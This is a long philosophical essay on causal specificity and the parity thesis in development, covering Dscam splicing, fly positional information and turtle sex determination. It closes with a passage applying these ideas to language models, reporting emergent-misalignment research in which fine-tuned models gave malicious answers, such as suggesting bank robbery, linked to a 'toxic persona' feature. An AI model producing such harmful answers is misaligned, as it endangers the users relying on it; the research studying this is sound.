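Weber expects critics to point out that hardly any of these proteins will ever exist, so he also gives a more modest figure. Suppose mutations replace the amino acids at two of the 333 positions. There are 333 × 332 / 2 = 55,278 pairs of positions and 20 × 20 = 400 ways to fill each pair, which makes 22,111,200 proteins, or 24.4 bits. He says two such mutations could easily occur within a few generations, and 24.4 bits is well above the 15.2 bits for splicing in *Dscam*.

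This figure is somewhat too high if each mutation changes only one base. A codon has three bases, each of which can change to three others, so a single change can turn it into only nine other codons. That allows at most 55,278 × 9 × 9, or about 4.5 million proteins, which is 22.1 bits. Weber's conclusion still holds with the lower figure, and he could also make up the difference by counting the kinds of mutation he leaves out, such as insertions and deletions.

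### Does splicing have a hidden reserve?

Griffiths and colleagues had anticipated a reply like this. They argued that the splicing machinery also changes over evolutionary time, so its biologically normal variation must be greater than the variation in any actual population. They asked that anyone who restricts variation to a relevant range do so rigorously for genetic and non-genetic causes alike. Weber seems open to the charge that he applies the restriction unevenly, since he counts mutants of the gene that may never have existed but only the splice variants that flies already make.

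Weber answers that splicing has no other variants to count. Measuring what splicing contributes requires keeping the transcript the same and changing only the splicing machinery. That machinery recognizes an intron by three short signals in the RNA, one at each end and one inside. If a mutation made the enzymes recognize different signals, those signals would be very unlikely to occur in the right places, so the cell would stop splicing the transcript altogether instead of making a new set of products.

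Evolution can also repeat, shuffle or invert exons, but Weber sets these changes aside because they alter the transcript itself. The splicing machinery sometimes cuts at a place that only resembles a splice signal, but Weber thinks such errors are too rare and random to add much specificity.

Keeping the transcript fixed is fair, since one likewise keeps the splicing machinery fixed when counting what mutations in the gene can do. The claim that nothing is held in reserve is more doubtful, because a mutation could change which existing exons the machinery joins without making it recognize entirely new signals. According to the summary in InteractiveFly, it is also unknown what prevents cells from splicing several of *Dscam*'s variable exons together. Suppose a mutation removed this safeguard for exon 6, so that the machinery could include any two of the 48 alternatives instead of just one.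 There are 1,128 such pairs, which would give 12 × 1,128 × 33 × 2 = 893,376 possible products, or 19.8 bits.

Most of those products might be useless to the fly, but so would many of the mutant proteins that Weber includes in his count. By the same standard, splicing probably has some reserve, though much less than a gene in which any base can change.

### One mutation or two

Weber's conclusion also depends on his decision to allow two mutations. He does not work out the results for other numbers of mutations in *Dscam* itself, but the calculation is short. The gene's coding sequence is about 6,000 bases long. Each base can change to three others, so a single change can produce 6,000 × 3 = 18,000 sequences. Two changes can produce about 162 million, because there are 6,000 × 5,999 / 2 pairs of positions and nine ways to change each pair.

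| Source of variation in *Dscam* | Number of variants | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Gene, no mutations | 1 | 0 |
| Gene, one base changed | 18,000 | 14.1 |
| Splicing, as found in flies | 38,016 | 15.2 |
| Gene, two bases changed | about 162 million | 27.3 |

The figures for mutations are upper limits on the number of different proteins. Roughly a quarter of single-base changes leave the amino acid the same, and different changes to one codon can give the same new amino acid.

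If one mutation is allowed, splicing still has more variants than the gene. If two are allowed, the gene may have over 4,000 times as many variants as splicing. Weber goes beyond the actual sequence because mutations happen all the time, but it is hard to see why he should allow exactly two. He might say that any number above one gives the same ranking. A parity theorist could reply that several generations also give the splicing machinery time to mutate.

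*Dscam* is an extreme case, however. Its human relatives have three splice variants each, so splicing specifies only 1.6 bits, far less than DNA does even if only single mutations are counted. Stotz cites an estimate that around 100 human genes have more than 5,000 splice variants, or 12.3 bits. A gene of 999 bases has 2,997 single mutants, or 11.5 bits. For genes with so many splice variants, the number of mutations allowed can again determine whether DNA or splicing specifies more, though for most genes it probably does not.

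Weber's figures also rest on the assumption that all the variants are equally likely, for which he criticised Griffiths and colleagues. In nature, almost every copy of a gene lacks any particular new mutation. If one copy of *Dscam* in 10,000 had a single random base change and the rest were identical, the entropy of the gene's sequence would be about 0.003 bits, not 14.1. The larger figure measures how much control an experimenter would have if she could choose freely among the mutants, not how much genes actually vary. That is a reasonable thing to measure if specificity means fine control.

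### How close the mapping is to one-to-one

In *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity*, Bourrat (2018) argues that mutual information captures only part of specificity. He imagines two strains of bacteria. In the first, a gene has four variants, two of which make the bacteria resistant to an antibiotic. In the second, the gene has two variants, one of which gives resistance. If the variants in each strain are equally likely, the mutual information between the gene and resistance is 1 bit in both strains.

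Yet the genes do not behave in the same way. In the second strain, replacing one variant with the other always changes whether the bacteria are resistant. In the first, replacing a variant with one of the other three changes this only two times in three. To capture the difference, Bourrat uses a quantity that he calls variation of causal information:

H(E | Ĉ) + H(Ĉ | E)

The first term is the uncertainty that remains about the effect when one knows the cause, and the second is the uncertainty about the cause when one knows the effect. Lower scores mean a closer match. Both terms are zero if the mapping is one-to-one, so the second strain scores 0. The first strain scores 1 bit, because knowing that a bacterium is resistant leaves two equally likely variants.

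One might object that Bourrat divides the first strain's variants too finely, because only two are relevant, "resistant" and "not resistant". Pocheville and colleagues had proposed merging states of a cause whenever that loses no information about the effect. Bourrat replies that biologists usually study many strains with the same technique, which replaces one physical sequence with another. If they merged variants in one strain but not in the next, they would be comparing different kinds of intervention.

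To compare causes with different amounts of variation, he divides the score by the total uncertainty about cause and effect together. In the example with four DNA sequences and a polymerase present half the time, this gives 2/3 for DNA and 1/2 for polymerase. The lower value means that polymerase is the more one-to-one cause, although both carry 1 bit of information about the RNA. DNA is less one-to-one because all four sequences have the same result, no RNA, whenever the polymerase is missing. With ten or more sequences, DNA becomes the more one-to-one cause.

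This result also depends on assuming that the cell lacks polymerase half the time. If polymerase is present 99 percent of the time, the scores are about 0.05 for DNA and 0.96 for polymerase, even with only four sequences. So in anything like a normal cell, DNA scores better than polymerase on both measures.

### Can specificity settle the dispute?

The comparison between DNA and splicing is less clear-cut, and it illustrates a worry about the whole approach. Ferreira Ruiz (2021) argues in *What is Causal Specificity About, and What is it Good for* that specificity combines two properties, neither of which implies the other. One, which she calls repertoire, is the number of states that the cause and effect can take. The other, connectedness, is how close the mapping between them is to one-to-one.

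A radio dial with 20 positions and 20 stations has a larger repertoire than one with four positions and four stations, but the two are equally well connected. A third dial with 20 positions, 12 of which bring in the same programme, is less well connected than either.

An on/off switch is then hard to place on the scale of specificity. Philosophers use it as their standard example of an unspecific cause because it has the smallest possible repertoire. But each of its positions has exactly one result, so its connectedness is perfect. Whether it belongs at the bottom or the top of the scale depends on which property matters more, and the definitions of specificity don't rank the two.

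Ferreira Ruiz does not think the measure in bits removes the difficulty, because it gives the same score to causes that seem different. The switch scores 1 bit. A cause with four states also scores 1 bit if two of them lead to one effect and two to another. So does a cause with two states, each of which leads at random to one of two effects, with four effects in all. She says that even if everyone agreed on which range of variation to count, it would still be unclear whether these three causes are equally specific. Bourrat's second measure separates the switch from the other two, but does not settle what to do when the two measures disagree.

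DNA and splicing can rank differently on repertoire and connectedness. A gene has an immense repertoire over all possible sequences, but the genetic code is redundant. On Bourrat's measure, where 0 is a perfect score, the step from DNA to protein scores about 0.3 if all the codons for amino acids are equally likely. Splicing in *Dscam* has a much smaller repertoire, but it would score 0 if each state of the splicing machinery led to its own product, as Weber supposes for the sake of the argument. DNA would then be the more specific cause by repertoire, and splicing by connectedness.

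Ferreira Ruiz sees two ways to respond. Philosophers could treat repertoire and connectedness as separate properties and ask about parity in each. This would give clear answers but might lose the original intuition about dials and switches. They could instead keep the combined notion and accept that it will not rank every pair of causes. Either way, she doubts that specificity is the best argument for or against parity.

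The doubt is reasonable when two causes are close. But when one is ahead in both repertoire and connectedness, as DNA is over polymerase in a normal cell, we can compare them without deciding which of the two properties matters more. And someone who wants a particular protein will usually care much more that at least one DNA sequence would produce it than that several would. For that purpose repertoire, at least of effects, matters more than connectedness, and the number of bits is a good guide to it.

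Ferreira Ruiz also asks whether a difference in degree makes DNA a metaphysically special cause, a question no calculation could answer. A parity theorist might accept all these figures and still deny that it does.

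## From protein sequence to cells, organs and traits

The best case for treating genes as special causes concerns the order of amino acids in a protein. But developmental systems theorists were mostly arguing about development, such as how an egg becomes a duckling that prefers its mother's call. Someone could accept all the figures for DNA and splicing and still question their relevance to development.

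Weber answers that a special role in protein synthesis is enough to refute the parity thesis. In *Causal Specificity, Biological Possibility and Non-parity* he claims only that DNA and messenger RNA are the most specific causes of a protein's "primary structure", its order of amino acids. But cells make proteins throughout development. Woodward understands the parity thesis as the claim that there is no principled difference between the causal roles in development, so one such difference would refute it.

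This argument works against the parity thesis as Woodward states it, but not against a parity theorist who concedes the point about proteins and denies that genes are special causes of *traits*. Suppose a gene has 1,000 equally likely variants, each of which yields a different protein. The animal grows eyes with 600 of these proteins and does not with the other 400. The gene then carries about 10 bits of information about the protein but only 0.97 bits about whether the animal has eyes.

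The loss follows from a general result in information theory, the data-processing inequality. If a gene affects a trait only through its protein, the gene can carry no more information about the trait than the protein does. A cause also can't carry more information about an effect than there is uncertainty about that effect. When a trait has only two forms, the limit is 1 bit for any cause, whether a gene or a temperature, however many states the cause has. Calcott reaches the same conclusion without the inequality, arguing that even a conclusive case that genes are the most specific causes of proteins would fall far short of showing that they are specific causes of anything further downstream.

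### Why cells with the same genes become different

A nerve cell and a muscle cell in the same animal descend from one fertilised egg and have nearly the same DNA. DNA sequence is therefore not an actual difference maker for cell type on Waters's definition, just as it is not for the sets of RNAs that Stotz asked about. This is the hardest case for extending Waters's argument from molecules to bodies.

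Embryologists encountered the problem before anyone knew what genes were made of. Weber, in *Philosophy of Developmental Biology* (2022), describes how Wilhelm Roux punctured single cells in frog embryos with a needle and got half embryos. Roux took this as evidence that embryonic cells divide unevenly, so that each daughter cell can form only its own part of the body. Hans Driesch then separated the cells of sea urchin embryos at the two-cell or four-cell stage, and each cell grew into a complete, slightly smaller larva. (Roux's half embryos turned out to be due to the dead cells still attached to them.) A cell that would normally have formed a quarter of a larva could form a whole one, and what it did form depended on its position and the size of the embryo.

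Driesch thought no mechanism could explain this. He argued that each part of the embryo behaved like the whole, so the mechanism would have to be present as a whole in each of its own parts, and that no machine is built like that. He instead postulated an immaterial factor, which he called entelechy. Weber points out that the presence of the whole genome in every cell does not fully answer Driesch, because biologists would still have to explain why cells in different positions activate different genes.

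Gene activity varies between cells, and so do the things that control it. Transcription factors, which are proteins that attach to DNA and turn nearby genes up or down, differ in concentration from cell to cell. Cells also receive different signals from their neighbours. Chemical marks on the DNA can keep a gene inactive long after the original signal has gone. Weber left such marks out of his selection because they seemed to affect only how much of a protein a cell makes. But nerve and muscle cells differ largely in how much of each protein they make, so his reason does not apply to differences between cell types.

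### Position in the fly embryo, measured in bits

In a fruit fly embryo, a cell's fate depends largely on its position between head and tail. Within about three hours of the egg being laid, a few "gap genes" are active in broad regions along the embryo. The concentrations of their proteins rise and fall from head to tail, so a cell's mixture of these proteins indicates where the cell is.

In *Positional information, in bits*, Dubuis, Tkačik and colleagues (2012) measured how much information the proteins of four gap genes carry about position in the embryo. They stained 24 embryos with fluorescent antibodies to the proteins, recorded the brightness along the middle 80 percent of each embryo, and calculated the mutual information between each protein's concentration and position. If a gene were only on in some regions and off in others, its protein could carry at most 1 bit, but each of the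 four carried more. The figure for the four proteins together comes from *Scale invariance in early embryonic development*.

| Protein | Information about position |
|---|---|
| Hunchback | 2.26 bits |
| Krüppel | 1.95 bits |
| Giant | 1.84 bits |
| Knirps | 1.75 bits |
| All four together | about 4.2 bits |

The figures for the individual proteins add up to 7.8 bits, but the joint figure is lower because the proteins carry partly overlapping information. The joint figure is enough to locate a cell with an error of about 1 percent of the embryo's length. It is not quite enough to identify every cell uniquely, which would take 5.9 bits for the roughly 58 nuclei that Dubuis and colleagues counted along this stretch.

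An error of 1 percent is smaller than the distance between neighbouring cells, but it is a standard deviation, so many individual errors are larger than 1 percent. McGough, Casademunt and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the last bits of positional information*, calculated that if errors in different cells were independent, about 16 percent of cells would get signals that put them in the wrong order with a neighbour. They estimated the shortfall in positional information at about 1.4 bits per cell.

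The errors are correlated, however. McGough and colleagues examined the stripes that form in 109 embryos when the next set of genes, the pair-rule genes, becomes active. They compared the positions of 21 stripes, seven for each of three genes. When one stripe lay too far forward, nearby stripes tended to as well. If the signals in two neighbouring cells are off in the same direction, the cells still end up in the right order. Once these correlations are counted, the available information is within about 2 percent of the amount needed for unique identities.

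It is less clear how a cell could benefit from correlations that extend so far along the embryo. Erez, Friedman and Nitzan (2026), in *Neighborhood-informed positional information for precise cell identity specification*, therefore asked how much a cell's immediate surroundings could add to the information about its position. In 38 embryos, gap proteins in a single cell carried 4.4 bits of this information, while those in the cell and its neighbours together carried 7.0. Specifying a unique position takes 6.49 bits, so enough information is available locally, but this doesn't show that cells use it.

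All of these figures come from observation, whereas Griffiths and colleagues count only values that an intervention has set. The difference matters because one thing can carry information about another without causing it, as a barometer does about the weather. There is some evidence from interventions, though. Flies that lack certain molecules normally supplied by the mother develop distorted stripes, and McGough and colleagues report that the usual relation between gap proteins and position predicts the distortions quantitatively. This is hard to explain unless the gap proteins, or something very closely tied to them, help place the stripes.

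The sequences of the gap genes are the same in every cell of an embryo, so they carry 0 bits about position, just as *Dscam*'s sequence carried none about which product a neuron makes. The differences between cells begin with the mother, who deposits RNA for a protein called Bicoid at the front end of the egg. She needs a working *bicoid* gene to do this, but the RNA's location makes the front of the egg different from the back.

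A gene-centred biologist could fairly reply that this is still a genetic explanation, because Hunchback and Bicoid are gene products. Whether it is depends on whether "genetic" covers the activity of genes or only their sequence. The arguments for DNA's high specificity were all about sequence, and calling both "genetic" doesn't make those arguments apply to activity.

### Temperature and the sex of turtles

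The causes that vary in the fly embryo are molecules inside the egg, but in the red-eared slider, a North American turtle, the weather can determine a hatchling's sex. Eggs incubated at 26 °C produce only males, those at 31 °C produce only females, and those at about 29 °C produce roughly equal numbers of each.

Suppose a biologist incubates 50 eggs at 26 °C and 50 at 31 °C. Temperature is then *the* actual difference maker for sex, because eggs kept at the same temperature produce hatchlings of the same sex, and swapping the DNA of two eggs would not change the sex of either hatchling. Temperature carries 1 bit of information about sex, the maximum possible, and DNA sequence carries none.

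If the biologist incubates all 100 eggs at 29 °C, about half will still be male, but temperature no longer varies, so it carries 0 bits of information about sex. At such intermediate temperatures, clutches can differ in sex ratio, partly because of inherited differences between families. Genes can then be actual difference makers for sex, a trait that textbooks use to illustrate environmental control.

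Genes are also involved at 26 °C. When researchers reduced the activity of the gene *Kdm6b* in slider eggs at this temperature, most of the surviving embryos developed as females. *Kdm6b* is therefore a cause of sex in Woodward's sense. But eggs at 26 °C and 31 °C have the same versions of the gene, and temperature changes how active it is. The experiment reveals part of the route from temperature to sex, and temperature is still the cause that varies.

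This is a bad case for using Weber's answer to rank genes above the environment. *Kdm6b* has an enormous number of possible sequences, each of which could matter to the protein, but they can determine only which of two sexes develops, and temperature can determine that too.

DNA does seem to matter for how sex responds to temperature. Alligator eggs produce females at 30 °C and nearly all males at 33 °C, so over this range warmth has the opposite effect from the one it has in sliders. The warm nest explains why an individual slider is female, but differences between the two species' genomes presumably explain why warmth makes sliders female and alligators male.

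### How a simple switch can set off a complex organ

The embryologist Scott Gilbert thinks developmental systems theorists have ignored a distinction of this sort. In a passage Calcott quotes, he complains that they put "all the participants" in development "on the same informational level". Gilbert calls causes instructive if they supply the specificity of a reaction, which often comes from the genome, and permissive if they are necessary but supply no specificity. Biologists disagree about how to apply the distinction to embryonic signals. Gilbert describes several as instructive, whereas Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart say nobody has ever found an instructive one.

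Woodward suggested that permissive causes are simply less specific. Calcott tests this idea with an imaginary device, the "Waddington box". A ball goes into one of two slots at the top, bounces down through rows of pins and lands in one of four buckets. The slots represent the presence or absence of a signal in the embryo, the arrangement of the pins represents the DNA, and the buckets represent the possible tissue types.

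With some restrictions on where the pins can go, there are 3,306,664 arrangements, and Calcott calculated where the ball would land in each. One arrangement sends every ball from the left slot into bucket 2 and every ball from the right slot into bucket 3. Another sends balls from the left slot into buckets 1 and 2 equally often, and balls from the right slot into 3 and 4 equally often. The slot carries 1 bit of information about the bucket in both cases, but it is a reliable switch only in the first. Calcott calls a cause precise when its state leaves nothing uncertain about the effect, as in the first arrangement.

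The pins carry less information about the bucket than the slots do, about 0.26 bits compared with 0.67, even though there are millions of pin arrangements and only two slots. On this measure alone, Woodward's comparison would make the pins the less specific cause.

Calcott thinks we should instead measure the pins' effect on the *relation* between slot and bucket, because that is what they control. The arrangements produce 5,683 different relations, and the pins carry about 8.2 bits of information about which one holds. So the slot is permissive because it works as a precise switch only when the pins are arranged correctly, and the pins are instructive because they give fine control over what the switch does.

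The turtles fit this analogy rather well. Nest temperature corresponds to the slot, male and female to the buckets, and the difference between a slider and an alligator to a difference in the pins. In real genomes, many of the pins would be stretches of regulatory DNA where transcription factors attach. These affect when and where a gene is active and need not alter the protein.

This gives DNA a role in development that goes beyond protein sequences, but it depends on which variation is counted. An animal's DNA hardly changes while it develops, just as the pins don't move while a ball is falling. Calcott counts changes that occur over evolutionary time, much as Weber does when he allows mutations. A parity theorist can accept that and still say that the instructions never differ among the cells of one embryo. Calcott himself says that being specific for developmental pathways "falls short"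 of being specific for the phenotype, the organism's observable traits.

Bourrat (2019), in *On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction*, objects that Calcott overlooks half of Woodward's account. Woodward discussed one-to-one specificity as well as fine control, and Bourrat thinks the one-to-one notion makes "precision" partly redundant. A precise cause meets only half of the one-to-one standard, because several of its states can lead to the same effect.

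Bourrat then proposes distinguishing instructive from permissive causes by comparing them directly, using mutual information and his own measure of how one-to-one they are. An instructive cause should score higher than a permissive one on both. In Woodward's radio example, the dial scores higher than the on/off switch on both measures when there are ten or more stations, so it qualifies as instructive, as DNA does when compared with a polymerase that is present half the time. With eight stations, the dial still carries more information than the switch (1.5 bits against 1), but the switch is slightly closer to one-to-one.

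Calcott, in *Further Clarification on Permissive and Instructive Causes*, admits that he did not address Woodward's second sense but denies that this spoiled his analysis. He shows that Bourrat's one-to-one score is 1 minus a rescaled version of mutual information. He also notes that the two measures can disagree about DNA, which has a vast range of effects but is far from one-to-one.

His best argument is about embryos. Bourrat likens instructive causes to triggers, such as striking a match, and permissive causes to background conditions, such as oxygen. But the transplanted cells in Spemann and Mangold's salamander were a trigger, and biologists concluded that they were permissive. The radio example also cannot capture what puzzled the embryologists, because a radio's switch works the same way wherever the dial is set. They wanted to know how such a simple signal could reliably produce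 something as complicated as a second head.

In a rejoinder, *Being Precise about Precision and One-to-One Specificity* (2019), Bourrat argues that precision does not differ from his own measure for Calcott's purposes and that an extended radio would serve as well as the box. He seems right that Calcott should have connected his terms to Woodward's. But his comparison of instructive causes with triggers still fails for Spemann's experiment. Calcott also pointed out that Bourrat's method would make neither the slots nor the pins instructive, because both carry little information about the bucket. Neither side needs to claim that there are two kinds of causation here, a claim Ehrenstein rejects according to the review *Kolja Ehrenstein, Causal Pluralism in the Life Sciences*. The slots and the pins both meet Woodward's ordinary definition of a cause.

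### When biologists disable a gene

A gene can also act as a simple switch. Flies that lack a working copy of *eyeless* have reduced eyes or none. In 1995 Georg Halder, Patrick Callaerts and Walter Gehring activated the gene in parts of the fly that normally form legs, wings and antennae, and eyes grew there. The corresponding mouse gene, which has a different sequence, also made extra eyes grow, and they were fly eyes. The gene starts eye development, but the eye's details depend on the thousands of other genes that then become active and on how the fly's cells regulate them.

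According to Baxter, many of biologists' gene-centred explanations come from knockouts and other loss-of-function studies, which distinguish only between a working gene and a disabled one. She therefore denies that biologists cite these genes for their causal specificity. Knockouts would be a strange method to choose if biologists wanted only the causes with the finest control.

She also thinks actual difference making is too blunt a criterion for these studies. The disabled gene varies in the experimental population because the researcher makes it vary, but that doesn't make the experiment illuminating. An example from Weber's 2022 book illustrates this, although he uses it for another purpose. Cyanide stops development by poisoning the cell's energy supply. If half the embryos in an experiment get cyanide, it is an actual difference maker for whether they develop, but a developmental biologist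 would learn little from the experiment.

One possible remedy is Woodward's one-cause-one-effect sense of specificity. Cyanide is unspecific in this sense because it disrupts nearly everything, while a knockout that removes one organ and leaves the rest of the animal in fair condition gives evidence about how that organ forms. This would help explain why biologists like certain knockouts, but it would not restore a general privilege for genes over other causes. Many knockouts have scattered effects, others have no obvious effect because something else compensates, and a brief change in temperature or a dose of a drug can sometimes be just as selective.

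### Vecchi and Weber on genes in development

Davide Vecchi argues in *DNA is not an ontologically distinctive developmental cause* (2020) that DNA neither determines development nor differs in kind from its other causes. From an analysis of developmental mechanisms, he concludes that DNA's causal role depends on the robustness of the processes in which it acts, meaning their ability to reach the same result despite disturbances. In Driesch's sea urchins, for example, a single cell from a four-cell embryo can still form a larva after the other three are lost.

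*Eyeless* can produce an eye on a fly's leg only because the cells there can carry out the rest of the process, and no change to *eyeless* would make a yeast cell produce an eye. This dependence is a good reason to reject the idea that DNA determines development. It is a weaker reason to deny that DNA differs from other causes, because a radio's dial also depends on the rest of the radio and still does something that the switch does not. Vecchi also needs to show that no such difference remains when the effect is a trait. The turtles and the fly embryo support this claim for differences *within* a species or a body, but not for differences between sliders and alligators.

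In his 2022 book, Weber defends the practice of picking out a few causes of development, including genes. His defence bears on Vecchi's emphasis on whole processes, but it is not a direct answer to Vecchi. Weber says he will not enter into the causal parity debate, though he thinks it has been productive.

Weber's main point is that biologists don't aim at complete explanations. John Dupré has argued that we cannot reduce his ability to walk upstairs to the abilities of his parts, because those parts depend on the whole organism. Weber replies that an explanation can leave out most of what an ability depends on and still correctly identify the causes that matter for the purpose at hand. The same reply can be made for DNA, since a gene can explain why one embryo differs from another even though it works only within a robust developmental system.

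Weber also lists ways in which causes differ besides fine control, including stability, actual variation and how selectively a molecule binds. Which of these matters depends on what the biologist is investigating. Genes have often been especially useful because researchers could find mutants, combine them and work out which processes had changed. Weber says that none of the molecular discoveries he discusses would have been possible without this approach. This is a strong methodological argument for studying genes, and Schaffner and Waters also gave arguments of this kind.

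It does not make genes the special causes of development, and Weber does not say that it does. He insists that embryologists had found real causes and real explanations decades before anyone identified the molecules involved. He states the field's guiding question as how cells with exactly the same genes come to follow different paths, and what causes them to activate different genes. The activity of genes is therefore part of what biologists have to explain.

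## Learned features, prompts and training data as causes of a language model's behaviour

Copies of the same language model, like cells with the same genes, can behave very differently, and one might cite several causes to explain why.

A language model is a program that continues a text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates how probable each possible next token is. The calculation depends on a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, which developers set by training the model on a huge body of text, the training data. The text a user supplies is the prompt. If the prompt or the training data had been different, the output could have been different, so both are causes of the output in Woodward's sense.

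Some causes of a model's behaviour are inside the network, and the field of mechanistic interpretability looks for them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes the field as an attempt to explain a model's behaviour by uncovering its causal mechanisms. Philosophers have started to contribute. *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, co-written by the philosopher Cameron Buckner, defends methods inspired by causal explanation in the philosophy of science. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) uses difference making for another purpose, to study how language models determine causal structure in text. But no philosopher seems to have applied causal selection or causal specificity to neural networks, so the comparison with genes that follows appears to be new and untested by critics.

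### What a learned feature is

As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A list of 2,000 numbers defines a point in a space with 2,000 dimensions. A learned feature is a direction in this space, or sometimes a single unit of the network, that tracks some property of the text, such as sarcasm. The further the point lies in that direction, the more active the feature is.

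Nobody designs these features, so researchers have to find them. One method is to average the activations for texts that have a property and subtract the average for texts that lack it. Another is to train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the activations from a much longer list of numbers, only a few of which are above zero at a time. Each number in that list has its own direction. Researchers usually label these directions by looking at the texts that activate them most, and the labels can be wrong.

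Researchers intervene on a feature by "steering" the model, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model is running. If h is the original list of activations, d the direction and α the strength, the new list is h + αd. Researchers intervene on a prompt by rewriting it. They intervene on training data mostly by fine-tuning, which means training copies of a finished model a little further, each on a different dataset.

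### What varies in three comparisons

Waters's criterion, that the cause should actually vary in the population, gives a different answer for each of three comparisons:

| Comparison | What varies | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| One model, many prompts | prompt, feature activity | training data, weights |
| One prompt, models with different training data | training data, weights, feature activity | prompt |
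| One prompt, one model, repeated sampling | random draws, then feature activity | prompt, training data, weights |

In the first comparison, suppose the model always outputs the most probable token. The same prompt then always gives the same output, and the prompt is *the* actual difference maker. The training data are only a potential difference maker, because a single model has only one training history.

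Feature activity also varies, but it doesn't compete with the prompt as a cause, because the prompt produces the activations that produce the output. The activations lie between prompt and output, as messenger RNA lies between DNA and protein. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) rely on an earlier proof that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations. They also recovered the prompts from the activations of three small models. The step from prompt to activations is therefore one-to-one, like transcription in bacteria.

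This is true of the activations as a whole, but not of a single feature. Many prompts could make a sarcasm feature equally active, so its activity preserves little of the prompt's content. Its activity also can't carry more information about the output than the prompt does, as long as the prompt alone determines how active the feature is. This condition no longer holds when a researcher steers the feature.

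In the second comparison, the prompt is the potential difference maker, like a nest at a constant temperature. The training data, like the genetic differences between sliders and alligators, account for how the models differ.

The third comparison arises because people usually have models draw each token at random according to its probability. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) asked each of their models eight questions, 30 times each. One model gave misaligned (roughly, malicious or harmful) answers 84 times out of 240, or 35 percent. Since 84 is not a multiple of 30, at least one question must have received both misaligned and other answers.

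When a language model gives two different answers to the same question, the random draws are the actual difference maker. Each feature is as active in one run as in the other when the model produces its first token. Once the tokens differ, the model is continuing a different text in each run, so feature activity also differs and may help explain how the rest of the answers diverge.

The random draws even satisfy INF, Woodward's condition for fine control, to a high degree, because with everything else fixed they can select among a vast number of answers. But the relation between draws and answers is very unstable, since the same draws would produce unrelated text after a different prompt. People also rarely want to know about the draws. Someone who asks why a model gives malicious answers usually wants to know why it gives them so often, and the training data explain that much better.

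### Prompting and steering towards the same behaviour

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts with features as ways to make a model include a chosen concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers. The researchers used 500 concepts and two small models from Google's Gemma 2 family. For prompting, another language model wrote an instruction to include the concept. For steering with features, the researchers tried 14 strengths, picked the best for each concept using half of the test questions and measured its performance on the other half.

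A language model graded every answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is low if any one of them is low. These are the average scores for some of the methods:

| Method | Overall score (0–2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| Best steering method, which learned its direction from labelled examples | 0.543 |
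| Difference between two averages | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

Part of the last method's poor score came from the choice of features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features to the tags users had put on online forum posts, instead of relying on labels a language model had written. They also chose a separate strength for each feature. Their features steered nearly as well as a common form of fine-tuning, but not as well as prompts. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that prompting may have an unfair advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions.

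These scores mainly measure how well a method can get a given concept into an answer, which is an on-off effect repeated for 500 concepts. They don't measure how many different answers the method can select among. The comparison is also uneven, because it sets a whole prompt against a single feature, much like comparing a whole gene with a single splicing protein. A researcher who could set all of a sparse autoencoder's thousands of features might have much finer control than one who could set only one.

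Wu and colleagues varied the steering strength and found that stronger steering always made the models worse at following instructions. In the earlier layers, it made the concept more prominent up to a point and then less so, which means that a feature's strength works as a dial over only part of its range.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured graded control more directly. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, yes-or-no questions about whether it would say things typical of a certain personality, such as a narcissist's. They varied how many earlier questions the prompt contained, up to 128, each answered as someone with that personality would answer it. Separately, they varied how strongly they steered the model towards that personality.

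The two interventions combined in a simple way. Let p be the probability that the model gives the answer that fits the personality. Then the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), are approximately

a·m + b + γN¹⁻ᵅ

where m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples in the prompt and b is the starting point. The researchers fitted the constants a, b, γ and α to the data. The formula's predictions for steering strengths that they had left out of the fit correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

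Steering can replace examples because their effects add in log-odds. Suppose the log-odds of a behaviour start at −4, a probability of about 2 percent. If the examples add 2, the probability rises to 12 percent, and if steering then adds another 2, it rises to 50 percent. A further 2 from either source raises it to 88 percent. The same change in log-odds can therefore have a small or large effect on the probability, depending on the starting value.

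Whether these interventions give fine control depends on the effect one chooses, as with Huntington's disease. Both give graded control over the *probability* of an answer, but each answer is only yes or no, so neither intervention can carry more than 1 bit of information about it. The formula holds only for moderate steering, and in some other models steering had no clear effect.

Bigelow and colleagues interpret their result in terms of belief. On this interpretation, examples give the model evidence that it should answer with a certain personality, while steering changes how probable that personality was before any examples. Mishra and colleagues object that two interventions can produce similar behaviour without producing the same internal states. The formula describes only the model's answers, so it cannot settle this disagreement alone.

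### From training data to a feature

The second comparison, between models with different training data, is where a feature has received the most attention. This comparison concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad example makes it misbehave much more widely.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o on correct or incorrect answers in areas such as health, law and car maintenance. Only the copies trained on incorrect answers gave malicious replies to unrelated questions. A copy trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

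The researchers ran the models on the same 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning to find out what had changed inside them. From the 2.1 million features in their sparse autoencoder, they selected 1,000 whose activity had risen and steered the original model with each. The feature with the strongest effect, which they named "toxic persona", is most active on the speech of morally dubious characters. Raising it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and lowering it in the misaligned copies reduced their misalignment. These interventions are good evidence that the feature is on a path from the training data to the behaviour, though probably not the only one.

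They also varied the proportion of bad examples while keeping the dataset at 6,000 examples. At 5 percent, the feature was already noticeably more active, but the model showed no misalignment in tests. Misalignment appeared at 25 percent for health advice and 75 percent for computer code. The training data therefore had a graded effect on the feature before it had any measurable effect on behaviour.

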